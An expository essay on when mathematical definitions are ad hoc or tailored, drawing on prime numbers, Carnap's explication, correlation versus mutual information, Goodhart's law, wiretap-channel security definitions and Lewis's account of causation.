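# Ad hoc and tailored definitions in mathematics, decision theory and AI alignment theory

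## Definitions in mathematics, and what it means to call one ad hoc

A mathematical definition fixes what a term means. Its author is free to choose that meaning, and the definition is not true or false in the way a theorem is, but it can still be a bad one. Words such as "information", "power" and "fairness" had meanings long before anyone proposed formulas for them, and a formula can fail to capture the informal concept even if every theorem about the formula is correct. Critics often call such a formula ad hoc, meaning roughly that its author has given no good reason for choosing it over the alternatives. This criticism appears in pure mathematics, statistics, decision theory (the study of rational choice) and AI alignment theory, which asks how to build AI systems that pursue what their designers intend. The criticism is imprecise, since mathematicians routinely choose definitions with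 theorems in mind, usually without objection.

The definition of a prime number is a familiar case. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. The words "greater than 1" seem tailored to the fundamental theorem of arithmetic: every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order of the factors. Textbooks exclude 1 because counting it as a prime would make the theorem as worded false. The number 6, for example, could then be written as 2·3, 1·2·3 or 1·1·2·3.

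This reason is weaker than it looks. Caldwell and Xiong (2012), in *What is the smallest prime?*, point out that mathematicians who counted 1 as a prime simply added a couple of words to the theorem. In a modern statement, which lists the distinct primes in increasing order as p₁ < p₂ < … < pₖ, adding "1 <" to the front of the list is enough. Good mathematicians were content with this. G. H. Hardy's textbook *A Course of Pure Mathematics* began its list of primes with 1 in six editions, the last in 1933. D. N. Lehmer, whose 1914 table of primes also starts at 1, remarked that those who left it out gained only "a slight simplification in the statement of certain theorems". He added that the same reasoning would exclude 2, the only even prime and an exception in many theorems, which would be a fair objection if convenience were the only reason to exclude 1.

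The better reason has to do with units. A unit is a number whose multiplicative inverse lies in the same number system. The ordinary integers have two units, 1 and −1. The Gaussian integers (numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers and i² = −1) have four, 1, −1, i and −i. Units can be added to any factorisation without changing it in an important way. In the Gaussian integers, 5 is both (2 + i)(2 − i) and (1 − 2i)(1 + 2i), but the second product is just the first with one factor multiplied by −i and the other by i. The "1 <" repair doesn't work here, because no ordering of the Gaussian integers respects their arithmetic. Excluding units from the primes does work. Caldwell, in *Why is the number one not prime?*, quotes a standard textbook definition that does this: a prime is an element, other than zero or a unit, that is not a product of two non-units. This definition excludes 1 because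 it is a unit, but does not exclude 2.

*Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, by Tappenden, gives a contrasting example, the invented predicate "x is a milkshake or Saturn". One can use it to write a "unified theory" of milkshakes and Saturn in which every sentence is true, but nothing is gained, because whatever is true of everything that is a milkshake or Saturn could have been found out about milkshakes and about Saturn separately. Tappenden warns that nobody can tell from the syntax of a definition whether it is artificial. The "or" looks artificial, but so does "greater than 1", which is an exception clause. Tappenden's main example is the Legendre symbol, a function in number theory whose three-case definition looks rigged but was vindicated by later mathematics. The exclusion of 1 has support that the milkshake predicate lacks, since it belongs to a distinction that mathematicians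 needed again in number systems far from the theorem about 6. A definition with that sort of support, independent of the one result it was introduced to prove, is a natural definition.

### Abbreviation and explication

How a definition can go wrong depends on what its author wants from it. The modest use is abbreviation. Gottlob Frege held that definitions in mathematics are shorthand which one could in principle do without, and so did Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell in *Principia Mathematica*. Sereni (2024), in *Definitions and Mathematical Knowledge*, quotes the latter pair's view that a definition is "the expression of a volition, not a proposition". Logicians have since said exactly what the shorthand must satisfy. Take a language L with rules of proof, and let L⁺ be the same language with a new term and its definition added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions*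 (2008) gives two conditions:

- Eliminability: for every formula of L⁺ there is a formula of L that is provably equivalent to it in L⁺.
- Conservativeness: any formula of L that is provable in L⁺ is already provable in L.

In ordinary arithmetic, "Gx means that x is greater than 3 and less than 10" is an acceptable definition. "Gx means that x is greater than y and less than 10" is not, because nothing fixes the value of y. G is true of 5 if y is 4 but false of 5 if y is 6, so the definition leads to a contradiction, from which one can prove anything.

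The definition of "prime" that admits 1 and the one that excludes it both pass the test, so choosing between them neither adds nor removes any fact about whole numbers. Anything proved using the word "prime" could have been stated and proved without it. The choice does change the meaning of the sentence "every number above 1 has a unique prime factorisation", which is false if 1 counts as prime. Any legitimate tailored definition, meaning one chosen so that a particular wanted result holds, likewise leaves the facts unchanged. It can make a false sentence true by changing what the sentence means, but the true sentence may not be worth having.

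Even a simple definition does more than abbreviate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the predicate G expresses a concept for which the old language had no single predicate, although the old language could already state every claim made with G. Whitehead and Russell conceded that defining something usually marks it as worth attention. An abbreviation can therefore waste a reader's attention or break one of the two conditions, but it cannot misrepresent anything, because it is not meant to represent anything.

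The more ambitious use of a definition is to replace an informal concept with a formal one, an exact condition or quantity. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, he took the idea partly from mathematics, where Karl Menger had defined "dimension" for topology in this spirit. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, describes two steps. First, one clarifies, informally and with examples, which use of the word is meant. Alfred Tarski's definition of truth, for instance, concerns "true" as applied to sentences, not as in "true friend". Then one lays down explicit rules for the replacement.

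Carnap asked four things of the replacement concept, each a matter of degree. It should be similar enough to the old concept to stand in for it where that matters. It should be more exact. It should be fruitful, meaning that one can state many general laws with it. Among candidates that do well on these counts, he preferred the simplest. His standard example is "fish". The everyday word once covered whales and served fishmongers well. Zoologists replaced it with something like "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales, and could then say much more in general about the remaining animals. For biology, this gain justified the loss of similarity, though the old concept might still suit a fishmonger better.

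Carnap's work on confirmation shows how exact definitions can help. He found that scientists use the word "confirms" for two different concepts. Evidence E absolutely confirms hypothesis H if the probability of H given E, written P(H | E), is above some threshold. E incrementally confirms H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H without E. If the threshold is 0.9, evidence that lowers a hypothesis's probability from 0.95 to 0.92 confirms it absolutely but counts against it incrementally. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap argued that this paradox comes from mixing assumptions about absolute confirmation with assumptions about incremental confirmation.

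Peter Strawson objected that to replace a concept, as explication does, is not to solve the philosophical problem one started with "but to change the subject". Carnap answered that many such problems are products of vague language, so a more precise language rightly makes them disappear. His answer is fair for Hempel's paradox, but less convincing when the original question remains after the new definition. If a statistician defines "reveals" to mean something else, someone who wants to know how much a medical test reveals about a disease still wants to know it, and a theorem about the new quantity helps them only if that quantity is similar to what they asked about. Most complaints about ad hoc definitions are about this kind of failure, which can occur only in explication.

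### Three complaints under one name

People who call a definition ad hoc may have any of three things in mind.

One ground for calling a definition ad hoc is that the reasons given for it support other definitions equally well. Set theorists define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}} because two pairs should be equal exactly when their first members are equal and their second members are equal. This definition meets that requirement, but so do {{y}, {x, y}} and many other constructions. It also has side effects that are not part of the ordinary idea of a pair, such as making x a member of a member of ⟨x, y⟩. Some formal systems keep proofs simple by defining any number divided by 0 as 0, which also has a side effect. In those systems, it is a theorem that two unequal numbers can give the same result when divided by the same number, since dividing either by 0 gives 0.

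Neither convention does any harm, because everyone knows which consequences to ignore. The stipulated value of x/0 is an open choice, meaning that the reasons for the definition don't determine it, and no sensible person reads a theorem that depends on it as a discovery about division. With a less familiar concept, it may be much harder to tell the side effects from the discoveries. Statisticians have long used correlation to measure how far one quantity depends on another, but it is seriously criticized as ad hoc when people read it as a measure of information. Mutual information is the usual example of a definition that isn't open to this criticism.

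Carnap held that a vague concept has no uniquely correct replacement, and Brun likewise allows several adequate ones. This does not make every explication ad hoc in this sense, because the reasons for a definition include its purpose. If the purpose is zoology, there are good reasons to define "fish" as "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate" rather than "thing a fishmonger sells". The complaint has force when, with the purpose settled, rival definitions would do equally well on every stated ground but give different answers to the questions people care about.

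Another complaint is that the author fitted the definition to a wanted result. By itself, this settles little. The same complaint can be made about defining the primes to exclude 1 and, if Imre Lakatos is right, about many of the better definitions in mathematics. He called definitions "proof-generated" when mathematicians extract them from the needs of a proof. But if someone chose a definition to make a theorem true, the theorem's truth is no evidence that the definition captured anything. The support has to come from elsewhere, as it came from the units in the case of the primes.

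The last complaint is that somebody patched the definition after a counterexample. Suppose a zoologist had dealt with whales by writing "fish, except whales". That definition excludes whales but still counts manatees as fish. "Cold-blooded" excludes both, because it names the feature that made whales a bad fit. Even so, "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate" includes sea turtles, and Brun offers it only as a simplification. Lehmer's jibe about 2 was a complaint of this sort. He was asking why 1 should be made an exception for being inconvenient when 2 is inconvenient too, and appealing to convenience doesn't answer that question.

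It is clearest to call a definition "tailored" if it was fitted to a result, "patched" if it was repaired, and "ad hoc" only if its stated reasons do not explain why its author chose it over its rivals. These complaints often occur together, but they are separate. The modern definition of "prime" is tailored but not ad hoc, because there is a good account of why mathematicians prefer it to the rival that admits 1. A threshold of 0.9 in the definition of absolute confirmation is ad hoc but not tailored, because no theorem required that number and nobody can say why it should not be 0.85. Tailored and patched definitions are more likely than most to be ad hoc, but each case has to be checked.

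### Ad hoc and unrigorous

An ad hoc definition can still be rigorous. Landsman, in *Rigour from rules*, adopts a description of mathematical rigour under which authors must deduce every new proposition from earlier ones and define every new notion using notions already explained, apart from the axioms and primitive terms they start from. This standard covers how a definition connects to earlier mathematics, but not whether it matches an informal concept. For example, "x is a milkshake or Saturn" is rigorous if "milkshake" and "Saturn" are.

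The history of calculus has the opposite case. To find how fast x² grows, Leibniz and his followers let x increase by an infinitely small amount dx. The square then increases by 2x·dx + dx². Dividing by dx gives 2x + dx, and they dropped the remaining dx as negligible to get 2x. But dx has to be nonzero when one divides by it and negligible a line later, and nobody could say what sort of number behaves like that. In the nineteenth century mathematicians replaced infinitesimals with limits. Let h be an ordinary increase in x. The rate of growth is L if, for every positive number ε, there is a positive δ such that the ratio of the increase in x² to h differs from L by less than ε whenever h is nonzero and smaller than δ in size. This ratio is 2x + h, so L is 2x and one can take δ equal to ε. The new definition uses only ordinary numbers and is fully rigorous.

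The people who used infinitesimals had a reason for the ratio they wrote down, which counts against calling their method ad hoc. Speed over a stretch of time is distance divided by time, and speed at an instant ought to be what one gets when the stretch is too short to matter. The ratio follows that thought closely, arguably more closely than the ε-δ definition of a limit that replaced it, which generations of students have found unnatural. Philosophers still disagree about how much of the original idea the later definition preserved. Tappenden describes Christopher Peacocke's suggestion that the later definition was implicit in what Newton and Leibniz were already doing, and Georges Rey's objection that the two men may have explicitly had in mind something that contradicts it. If Rey is right, calculus lost some of what Carnap called similarity when it became rigorous.

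In the 1960s Abraham Robinson constructed a number system that contains infinitesimals and obeys exact rules. In this system the ratio for x² is still 2x + dx, and the rate of growth is 2x, the ordinary number infinitely close to that ratio. This gave the old method the foundation it had lacked for almost three centuries, and the reason for dividing by dx was the same one Leibniz's followers had.

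## The argument from information theory: correlation and mutual information

Infinitesimals lacked rigour but had good reasons behind them. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth worries about rigorous formulas with weak reasons behind them, because he expects them to fail when someone relies on them. *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?* (2021), which he published as johnswentworth, makes the case with a story about military secrets. When a reader asked for a reference, he confirmed that the story was invented.

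The story is set in the early twentieth century, when people want to measure how much information one variable contains about another, such as how much a noisy thermometer reading contains about the real temperature of an engine. The statistician Karl Pearson suggests using the square of his correlation coefficient. Engineers from Bell Telephone then take a contract to build secure communications for the military. They want the data an enemy can see, Y, to contain no information about the secret message, X, so they design the system to make the correlation between X and Y zero. A few years later, a colonel complains that the enemy has been reading the messages. Claude Shannon, a researcher at Bell Labs, advises the engineers to aim for zero mutual information instead, which makes the messages much harder for the enemy to read.

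### Two measures of dependence

E[X] denotes the average value of X. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], and the correlation coefficient ρ(X, Y) is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. ρ(X, Y) lies between −1 and 1, and it equals −1 or 1 only when one variable is an exact linear function of the other.

Mutual information is built from entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which measures in bits how uncertain X is. H(X | Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. The mutual information is the difference:

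I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))].

The second form compares the actual joint distribution of X and Y with the one they would have if they were independent. The encyclopedia article *Mutual information* explains that this comparison is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so zero mutual information means that X and Y are independent.

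Zero correlation doesn't guarantee that a leak reveals nothing about the secret. Suppose the secret X is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the leak is Y = X². Then E[X] is 0, and E[XY] is the average of X³, which is also 0 because −8, −1, 1 and 8 cancel out. The correlation is therefore 0. But anyone who sees that Y is 4 knows that X is 2 or −2. X has 2 bits of entropy, and only 1 bit, the sign, is left after seeing Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Engineers whose target was zero correlation would have met it while giving away half of the message. If X² had been the secret and X the leak, the correlation would still have been 0, but they would have given away the whole secret.

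Pearson's correlation works well in the common case where X and Y are jointly normal (their joint distribution is a two-dimensional bell curve). Princeton LIPS's *Correlation and Mutual Information* shows that their mutual information is then −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. Zero correlation therefore implies independence, and the two measures always agree about which of two pairs is more strongly dependent. But an enemy trying to read messages may also exploit dependence between variables that are not jointly normal, where these guarantees can fail.

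### Reasons that fit too many formulas

Wentworth gives three reasons for choosing squared correlation. It is zero if neither variable gives information about the other. A value of one means that one variable gives complete information about the other. It is symmetric, so X gives as much information about Y as Y gives about X. An additional advantage is that it is easy to calculate and estimate.

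His objection is that other formulas satisfy the same reasons. One of his examples is the squared correlation of e^X and e^Y, which does satisfy them. If X and Y are independent, so are e^X and e^Y, and the result is zero. If the result is one, e^Y is a linear function of e^X, so each variable determines the other, since different numbers have different exponentials. Swapping X and Y changes nothing. Yet for the four-valued X above with Y = X², the exponential version gives about 0.14 where the original gives 0. The reasons don't determine which answer is right, and the engineers needed to know that. Switching to exponentials would not have solved their problem, because if e^X is 1, 2, 4 or 5 with equal probability and e^Y = (e^X − 3)², the exponential version gives 0 and the original does not.

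Wentworth's other example, the squared correlation of X² with sin(Y) + 2Y − 3, does not quite work. The second expression determines Y because it always increases with Y, but X² does not determine the sign of X. Even with a score of one, someone who knows Y could not tell whether X is positive or negative. The formula also isn't symmetric in X and Y. The argument still holds, because applying any strictly increasing function to both variables gives a valid rival. There are infinitely many of these, including the squared correlation of X³ and Y³.

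Step by step, the argument is as follows:

1. People who use a formula in place of an informal concept expect it to have the concept's other properties too. The engineers expected that if Y contained no information about X, nobody could use Y to read X.
2. An adversary will search for the cases where the formula and the concept come apart.
3. The reasons for squared correlation support many other formulas equally well.
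4. Those reasons therefore don't show that squared correlation is the formula that matches the concept, and give little ground for expecting it to have the concept's other properties.
5. The reason for mutual information fits only one formula. If the reason is right about the concept, that formula matches it and should have its other properties.

Wentworth concludes that when a formula has many rivals, its users have lost their main reason to expect it to hold up, though he does not claim that it must fail. He accepts that trying a definition on many problems and proving theorems about it can also show how robust it is, but there are too many possible formulas to test them all this way. If a well-supported definition lacks a property people expected, he thinks the expectation may be wrong, in which case it should be possible to turn the mathematics into an example that shows why.

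Step 5 rests on an argument about sending messages. Telling somebody the value of the four-valued X takes 2 binary digits, but only 1 if they already know Y = X², since they then need only the sign. The 1 digit saved is the mutual information between X and Y. In general, the best code for X uses an average of at least H(X) digits and less than H(X) + 1. The excess comes from having to use whole digits, and it shrinks when the sender encodes many values together. For example, a variable with three equally likely values has an entropy of about 1.585 bits. The best code for one value at a time uses 1, 2 and 2 digits, an average of 1.67. Five successive values of it have 243 possible combinations, which fit into 8 digits, or 1.6 per value.

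So if information is whatever reduces how much has to be transmitted, the formula is fixed except for the unit. Shannon's axioms for entropy are a separate way to derive it. Wentworth acknowledges that the argument involves a couple of approximations. One reader thought they mattered, since mutual information is the relevant quantity for a channel used infinitely many times and is not very informative about a channel used once.

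### Goodhart's law and "True Names"

Wentworth describes correlation as a proxy for information, a measure that usually moves with what one cares about but can diverge from it. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In a well-known story, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made, and it produced tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded it for total weight instead, it produced nails like lumps of steel.

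The law holds only under certain conditions. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), Sven Neth examines a model in which true value depends on several features of the world and the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who introduced the model, proved that if the optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value.

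Whether that is harmful depends on the details. In Neth's example, value is happiness x plus beauty y, neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Someone who maximises happiness alone reaches x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if they started at x = y = 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if they started at x = y = 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition under which optimising a proxy can lower true value by any amount, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. Neth objects that the feature may not be able to fall that far. The condition also excludes any true value with a lower bound, though optimising a proxy can do harm in those cases too.

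Correlation resembles the proxies in this model because it depends on the average of XY and ignores others, such as the average of X²Y, which revealed the secret in the four-valued example. But in Wentworth's story the engineers push correlation to zero, and the enemy looks for whatever they left out instead of maximising the proxy. This is harder for a designer, because the enemy needs to find only one weakness.

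*Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) offers mutual information as a counterexample to the view, which some people draw from Goodhart's law, that every formula is an imperfect proxy and will break under enough pressure. Wentworth calls this view basically wrong. In his example, electronic equipment leaks a secret through a radio signal. A clever adversary may still learn something from fourth-order statistics (averages of products of four values, such as X²Y²) if the signal merely has zero correlation with the equipment's internal activity, but can learn nothing if the mutual information is zero. This is correct, because zero mutual information implies independence, which means that every possible secret is exactly as probable after one sees the signal as before.

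Wentworth calls a formulation this robust a "True Name" and hopes to find others for concepts such as goals and optimisation, though these may not exist. His final test for a True Name is a proof, backed by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than reasons that fit only one formula. Mutual information passes the test in the radio example because of a theorem about independence, which holds regardless of any interest in saving bits.

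### Must the reasons pick out exactly one definition?

A reader of the 2021 essay asked why there should be only one formula that fully captures a concept. Wentworth replied with an example from geometry. The equation x² + y² + z² = 1 has infinitely many solutions, which form a sphere. If you meant the sphere, the equation specifies it completely. If you meant a particular circle on the sphere but had no reason to prefer one over another, adding the equation z = 4x − y would give you a circle, but an ad hoc one. The set of solutions should match the concept, so a fuzzy concept should have a definition that is fuzzy in the same places.

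This is a good reply, but it weakens the moral of the Bell Telephone story. The engineers needed X and Y to be independent, and mutual information is only one of many measures that are zero exactly when two variables are independent. They could have reached another by patching. In the story, one patch is to require that functions such as X² and sin(Y) also be uncorrelated, which soon gets complicated. But another reader pointed out that requiring *all* functions of X to be uncorrelated with all functions of Y is equivalent to requiring zero mutual information. To see why, take the function that is 1 when X has some particular value and 0 otherwise, and a similar function for Y. If these two are uncorrelated, the probability that X and Y both have those values is the product of the separate probabilities. If that is true for every pair of values, X and Y are independent.

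The patch is an existing definition, Hans Gebelein's maximal correlation, which is the largest correlation that any function of X can have with any function of Y. Alfréd Rényi, in *On Measures of Dependence* (1959), listed seven "rather natural" postulates for a measure of dependence and found that maximal correlation meets all of them. According to Bell's *Mutual Information and Maximal Correlation as Measures of Dependence* (1962), it was the only measure Rényi considered that did. Maximal correlation is zero only when X and Y are independent, so engineers who had reduced it to zero would have avoided the problem with the colonel.

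The choice between the two measures matters when some information leaks. Bell took up Kramer's question of whether maximal correlation and mutual information always rank pairs of variables in the same order. A simple case shows that they don't. Suppose one leak reveals one random bit of a message with certainty, and another reveals eight random bits, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. The first has a maximal correlation of 1 and a mutual information of 1 bit. The second has a maximal correlation of 0.9 and a mutual information of about 5.7 bits. Which leak is worse depends on what the enemy can do with one certain bit or eight doubtful ones, and the question "how much information?" is too vague to settle it.

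Another commenter raised a similar problem with mutual information. Suppose someone needs to know a number between 1 and 10. Telling them whether it is odd or whether it is above 5½ gives them 1 bit either way. If they only need to be roughly right, the second answer is far more useful. Wentworth replied that people usually care about rough size because it affects more of the world. The rough height of a wall determines whether a bookcase fits and where the shadow falls, while hardly anything depends on whether the number of bricks is odd. That may explain why people want the rough height, but it doesn't make mutual information a measure of what they want. Carnap's first step, clarifying which use of a word is meant, comes before any argument that the formula is unique.

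The reasons for a definition can also turn up late. One reader suggested that variance, the average squared distance from the mean, was ad hoc, since the average distance would also measure spread and the best argument for squaring was that it made calculation easier. Replies gave better reasons, which show that variance is not ad hoc for someone who has to add up many small errors. The variances of independent variables add up. If two independent variables are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, each has variance 1 and their sum has variance 2, whereas the average distance is 1 for each variable and still 1 for the sum. Also, by the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent copies of a variable approaches a bell curve whose width depends on the variable's variance and on no other measure of its spread.

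### Information that nobody can use

Some objections concern whether mutual information is the right measure for real observers. A reader of Wentworth's essay gave an example that uses a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. If someone computes hash(X) and hash(X + 1) for a random number X and then deletes X, the two values share a lot of mutual information, but no one with limited computing power can find the connection.

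The mutual information between hash(X) and hash(X + 1) depends on the length of X. Suppose the hash function has 256-bit outputs and behaves like a random function. If X is 128 bits long, hash(X) almost certainly determines X and therefore hash(X + 1), so the two share about 128 bits. If X is only 20 bits long, they share about 20 bits, but anyone can find the connection by trying all of the roughly one million values of X. If X is much longer than 512 bits, there are enough values of X to produce practically every pair of outputs, and the mutual information is close to zero. The objection therefore needs an X that is too long to search but not too long compared with the output.

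Within those limits, it shows that correlation can miss information that an observer could use, while mutual information can count information that they couldn't. Overcounting is the safe error for someone keeping secrets, but requiring zero mutual information would rule out most modern encryption, which relies on problems that are merely too hard to compute.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information for observers with limited computing power as the improvement in their predictions when they see the data, using only predictors from a chosen family. This quantity equals ordinary mutual information if the family is unrestricted, and the coefficient of determination R² under suitable restrictions. For linear prediction from one variable, R² is the squared correlation. Decrypting a message can create usable information, even though processing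 data can never increase its mutual information with anything.

This is a much better justification for squared correlation than the three in the story. Squared correlation measures how well a straight-line function of one variable can predict the other. For the four-valued X with Y = X², the best straight-line prediction of X from Y is 0 for every value of Y, so the squared correlation is correctly 0. The engineers mistakenly assumed that the enemy could make only straight-line predictions.

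Another problem is that measurement cannot confirm zero mutual information. The obvious estimator puts the observed frequencies into the formula. Even if the variables are independent, the frequencies in a finite sample almost never fit independence exactly, and any mismatch makes the estimate positive. Lumina's *Estimation of mutual information* reports experiments in which this estimator returned about 0.6 when the true value was 0.1. Better estimators reduce the bias, but no finite sample can rule out a small dependence.

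Correlation has the same problem, so this is not a reason to go back to it. Cryptographers usually address the problem by using a system's design to prove independence. The one-time pad, for example, pairs each message bit with a random secret key bit and flips the message bit if the key bit is 1. If the key is random and the sender uses it only once, every possible ciphertext is equally likely whatever the message is, so the mutual information between message and ciphertext is exactly zero, and no one has to estimate it. Proving independence is harder for a radio signal leaking from a physical device, because a proof can only be about a model of the device.

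### A test in real cryptography

The wiretap channel, studied in cryptography, is a real counterpart to the Bell Telephone problem. A sender transmits to a receiver over a noisy channel while an eavesdropper listens over a noisier one. The sender and receiver share no secret key, and the eavesdropper has unlimited computing power, so the hash objection does not apply. Research on wiretap channels began in the 1970s and used mutual information from the start. The argument from uniqueness should work here if it is reliable.

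The first definition of security required I(M; Z)/m to approach zero, where M is a random message of m bits, with every string equally likely, and Z is the signal that reaches the eavesdropper. This allows a scheme to leak √m bits of every message, which is a thousand bits of a million-bit message. Later researchers dropped the division by m and required I(M; Z) itself to approach zero, but they still assumed that every message was equally likely. Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy, in *Semantic Security for the Wiretap Channel* (2012), called even the stricter condition "extraordinarily weak", because real messages, which may be files or votes, aren't random. Compressing them first doesn't help, since a vote remains a choice among very few options.

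Suppose a scheme leaks only whether a 20-bit message equals one particular string. If all 1,048,576 messages are equally likely, the answer is almost always no, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the answer, about 0.00002 bits. Now suppose the string means "attack at dawn" and the sender uses it half the time. The same scheme now leaks 1 bit, and the eavesdropper always knows whether the attack is coming. Testing on random messages would probably also have missed the problem, since a thousand of them have only about a one in a thousand chance of including the string.

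Mutual information depends on how likely each message is, which the designer of a scheme doesn't control. Users decide what to send, and an eavesdropper may already know that the message is one of two. A claim that a scheme is secure therefore has to hold for every distribution of messages. Bellare and colleagues proposed measuring security by the largest value of I(M; Z) over all distributions of M, which they called mutual-information security. For the leak in the example, that maximum is 1 bit.

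Exactly zero mutual information would have been safe even with the old definition. If every string is possible and I(M; Z) is exactly zero, the signal has the same distribution whatever the message is, so it reveals nothing under any other message distribution either. Wentworth's claim about zero mutual information therefore still holds. But in wiretap schemes the mutual information only approaches zero, and a small number of bits under one distribution can be a large number under another. A different measure, such as maximal correlation, would not have solved this. For example, a leak might always be "yes" for the particular string and a coin flip for every other message. Its maximal correlation is about 0.001 with uniform messages, but about 0.58 if the sender uses the string half the time.

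The bits-saved argument fixes the formula for mutual information given a joint distribution, but it doesn't determine which distribution to use. For years the wiretap researchers used the uniform distribution. Step 5 of Wentworth's argument requires a reason that settles every choice that matters to the purpose. For secrecy, the number of bits saved is not such a reason, because it leaves the choice of distribution open.

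Bellare and colleagues weren't satisfied with the repaired definition on its own. Why should the number of bits saved measure privacy? They said that this intuition was "alien to cryptographers", who prefer to ask directly what an eavesdropper can do. Goldwasser and Micali's semantic security, the standard definition in cryptography, requires that an encrypted message should hardly help anyone compute anything about it, such as its first bit. The wiretap version defines the eavesdropper's advantage as

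max over f and M of ( max over A of Pr[A(Z) = f(M)] − max over S of Pr[S(m) = f(M)] ).

Here f(M) is the fact the eavesdropper wants to know, A is any method of guessing it from the signal, and S is any method of guessing it from the length of the message alone. In the attack example, let f(M) be whether the message is the particular string. If messages are uniform, always guessing "no" is wrong only about once in a million, so the signal adds almost nothing. If the sender uses the string half the time, the signal raises the chance of a correct guess from ½ to 1, an advantage of ½. The definition covers this case because it takes the maximum over M.

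A third definition, distinguishing security, is easier to work with. The eavesdropper picks any two messages, the sender encrypts one of them at random, and the eavesdropper guesses which. If the guess is right with probability p, the eavesdropper's advantage is 2p − 1. In the attack example the advantage is 1, since the eavesdropper can choose the particular string and any other message. Bellare and colleagues proved that this advantage is at least as large as the semantic advantage and at most twice as large.

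They also proved that the eavesdropper's distinguishing advantage d is at most √(2μ), where μ is the largest mutual information over all message distributions. If the message is one of the eavesdropper's two choices with equal probability, the mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of message and signal and the distribution they would have if they were independent. By Pinsker's inequality, this divergence is at least twice the square of the statistical distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the two distributions. That distance is d/2, so μ is at least 2(d/2)² = d²/2, and d is therefore at most √(2μ).

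If the mutual information were at most 0.00002 bits for every message distribution, the eavesdropper could tell two messages apart with an advantage of at most about 0.006, which means guessing correctly at most about 50.3% of the time. In the example, the mutual information is 0.00002 bits for uniformly distributed messages, but the eavesdropper guesses correctly every time.

In the other direction, μ is at most 2d log₂(2ᶜ/d) if the sender's ciphertext has c bits. A scheme is therefore secure in the mutual-information sense exactly when it is semantically secure, with both quantities approaching zero. This theorem connects the formula to what an eavesdropper can learn, which the bits-saved argument could not do. Researchers still use the repaired definition. *Bounds on the Statistical Leakage-Resilience of Shamir's Secret Sharing* (2024), which is about ways of splitting a secret among several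 people, takes both the maximum over message distributions and the square-root bound from this work.

The older definition, which considers only random messages, is weaker in general but remains useful in some cases. To show the weakness, Bellare and colleagues describe a channel that transmits two messages perfectly, all zeros and all ones, and scrambles the rest. They admit that this example may seem artificial, but their longer paper, *A Cryptographic Treatment of the Wiretap Channel* (2012), gives another in which the noise flips each bit with a fixed probability. They also prove that for certain channels and encryption schemes with a suitable linear structure, security for random messages implies security for all messages. They used a theorem of this kind for their own scheme, first proving it secure for random messages because that was easier.

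## What goes wrong when a definition is fitted to a result

The engineers in Wentworth's story picked correlation because it looked reasonable and was easy to calculate. People also pick definitions to make a particular theorem true or a particular case come out right. This can cause at least four problems, and a definition that avoids one of them may still have the others.

### A theorem about a different concept

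Under the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causation, if A causes B and B causes C, then A always causes C. In his sense, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second, and A causes C if a chain of such dependences leads from A to C. Joining a chain from A to B with a chain from B to C gives a chain from A to C.

Joseph Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) discusses a story that casts doubt on this. Billy has a mild illness. Monday's doctor gives him a dose of medicine, so Tuesday's doctor doesn't. One dose is harmless, but two would kill him. Monday's treatment causes Tuesday's doctor to leave Billy untreated, and that causes Billy to be alive on Wednesday. By the chain definition, Monday's treatment therefore causes Billy to be alive on Wednesday. But he would still have been alive without it, after one more day of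 illness.

The theorem that causation is transitive holds here because of how Lewis defined "cause." Applying it to causation as people ordinarily understand it requires the further premise that his chain definition agrees with the ordinary concept in the cases where transitivity was in doubt. The proof doesn't support that premise, because it would work equally well if the two disagreed. Reading it therefore shouldn't resolve anyone's doubts about the case of Billy's doctors.

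The best reply is that a definition fitted to a result may have other support. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots and kills someone, and a supervisor would have fired if the trainee hadn't. The death doesn't depend on the trainee's shot, but it depends on the bullet in mid-air, since by then the supervisor has put her gun away, and the bullet depends on the shot. The chain definition correctly makes the trainee's shot a cause, which is a reason to use chains even if you don't care about transitivity.

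### Conclusions drawn from a name

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until he shows that the loop understands something, and he is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 does part of what understanding involves. Melanie Mitchell later used his phrase to name one of the fallacies she identified about AI, as *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts.

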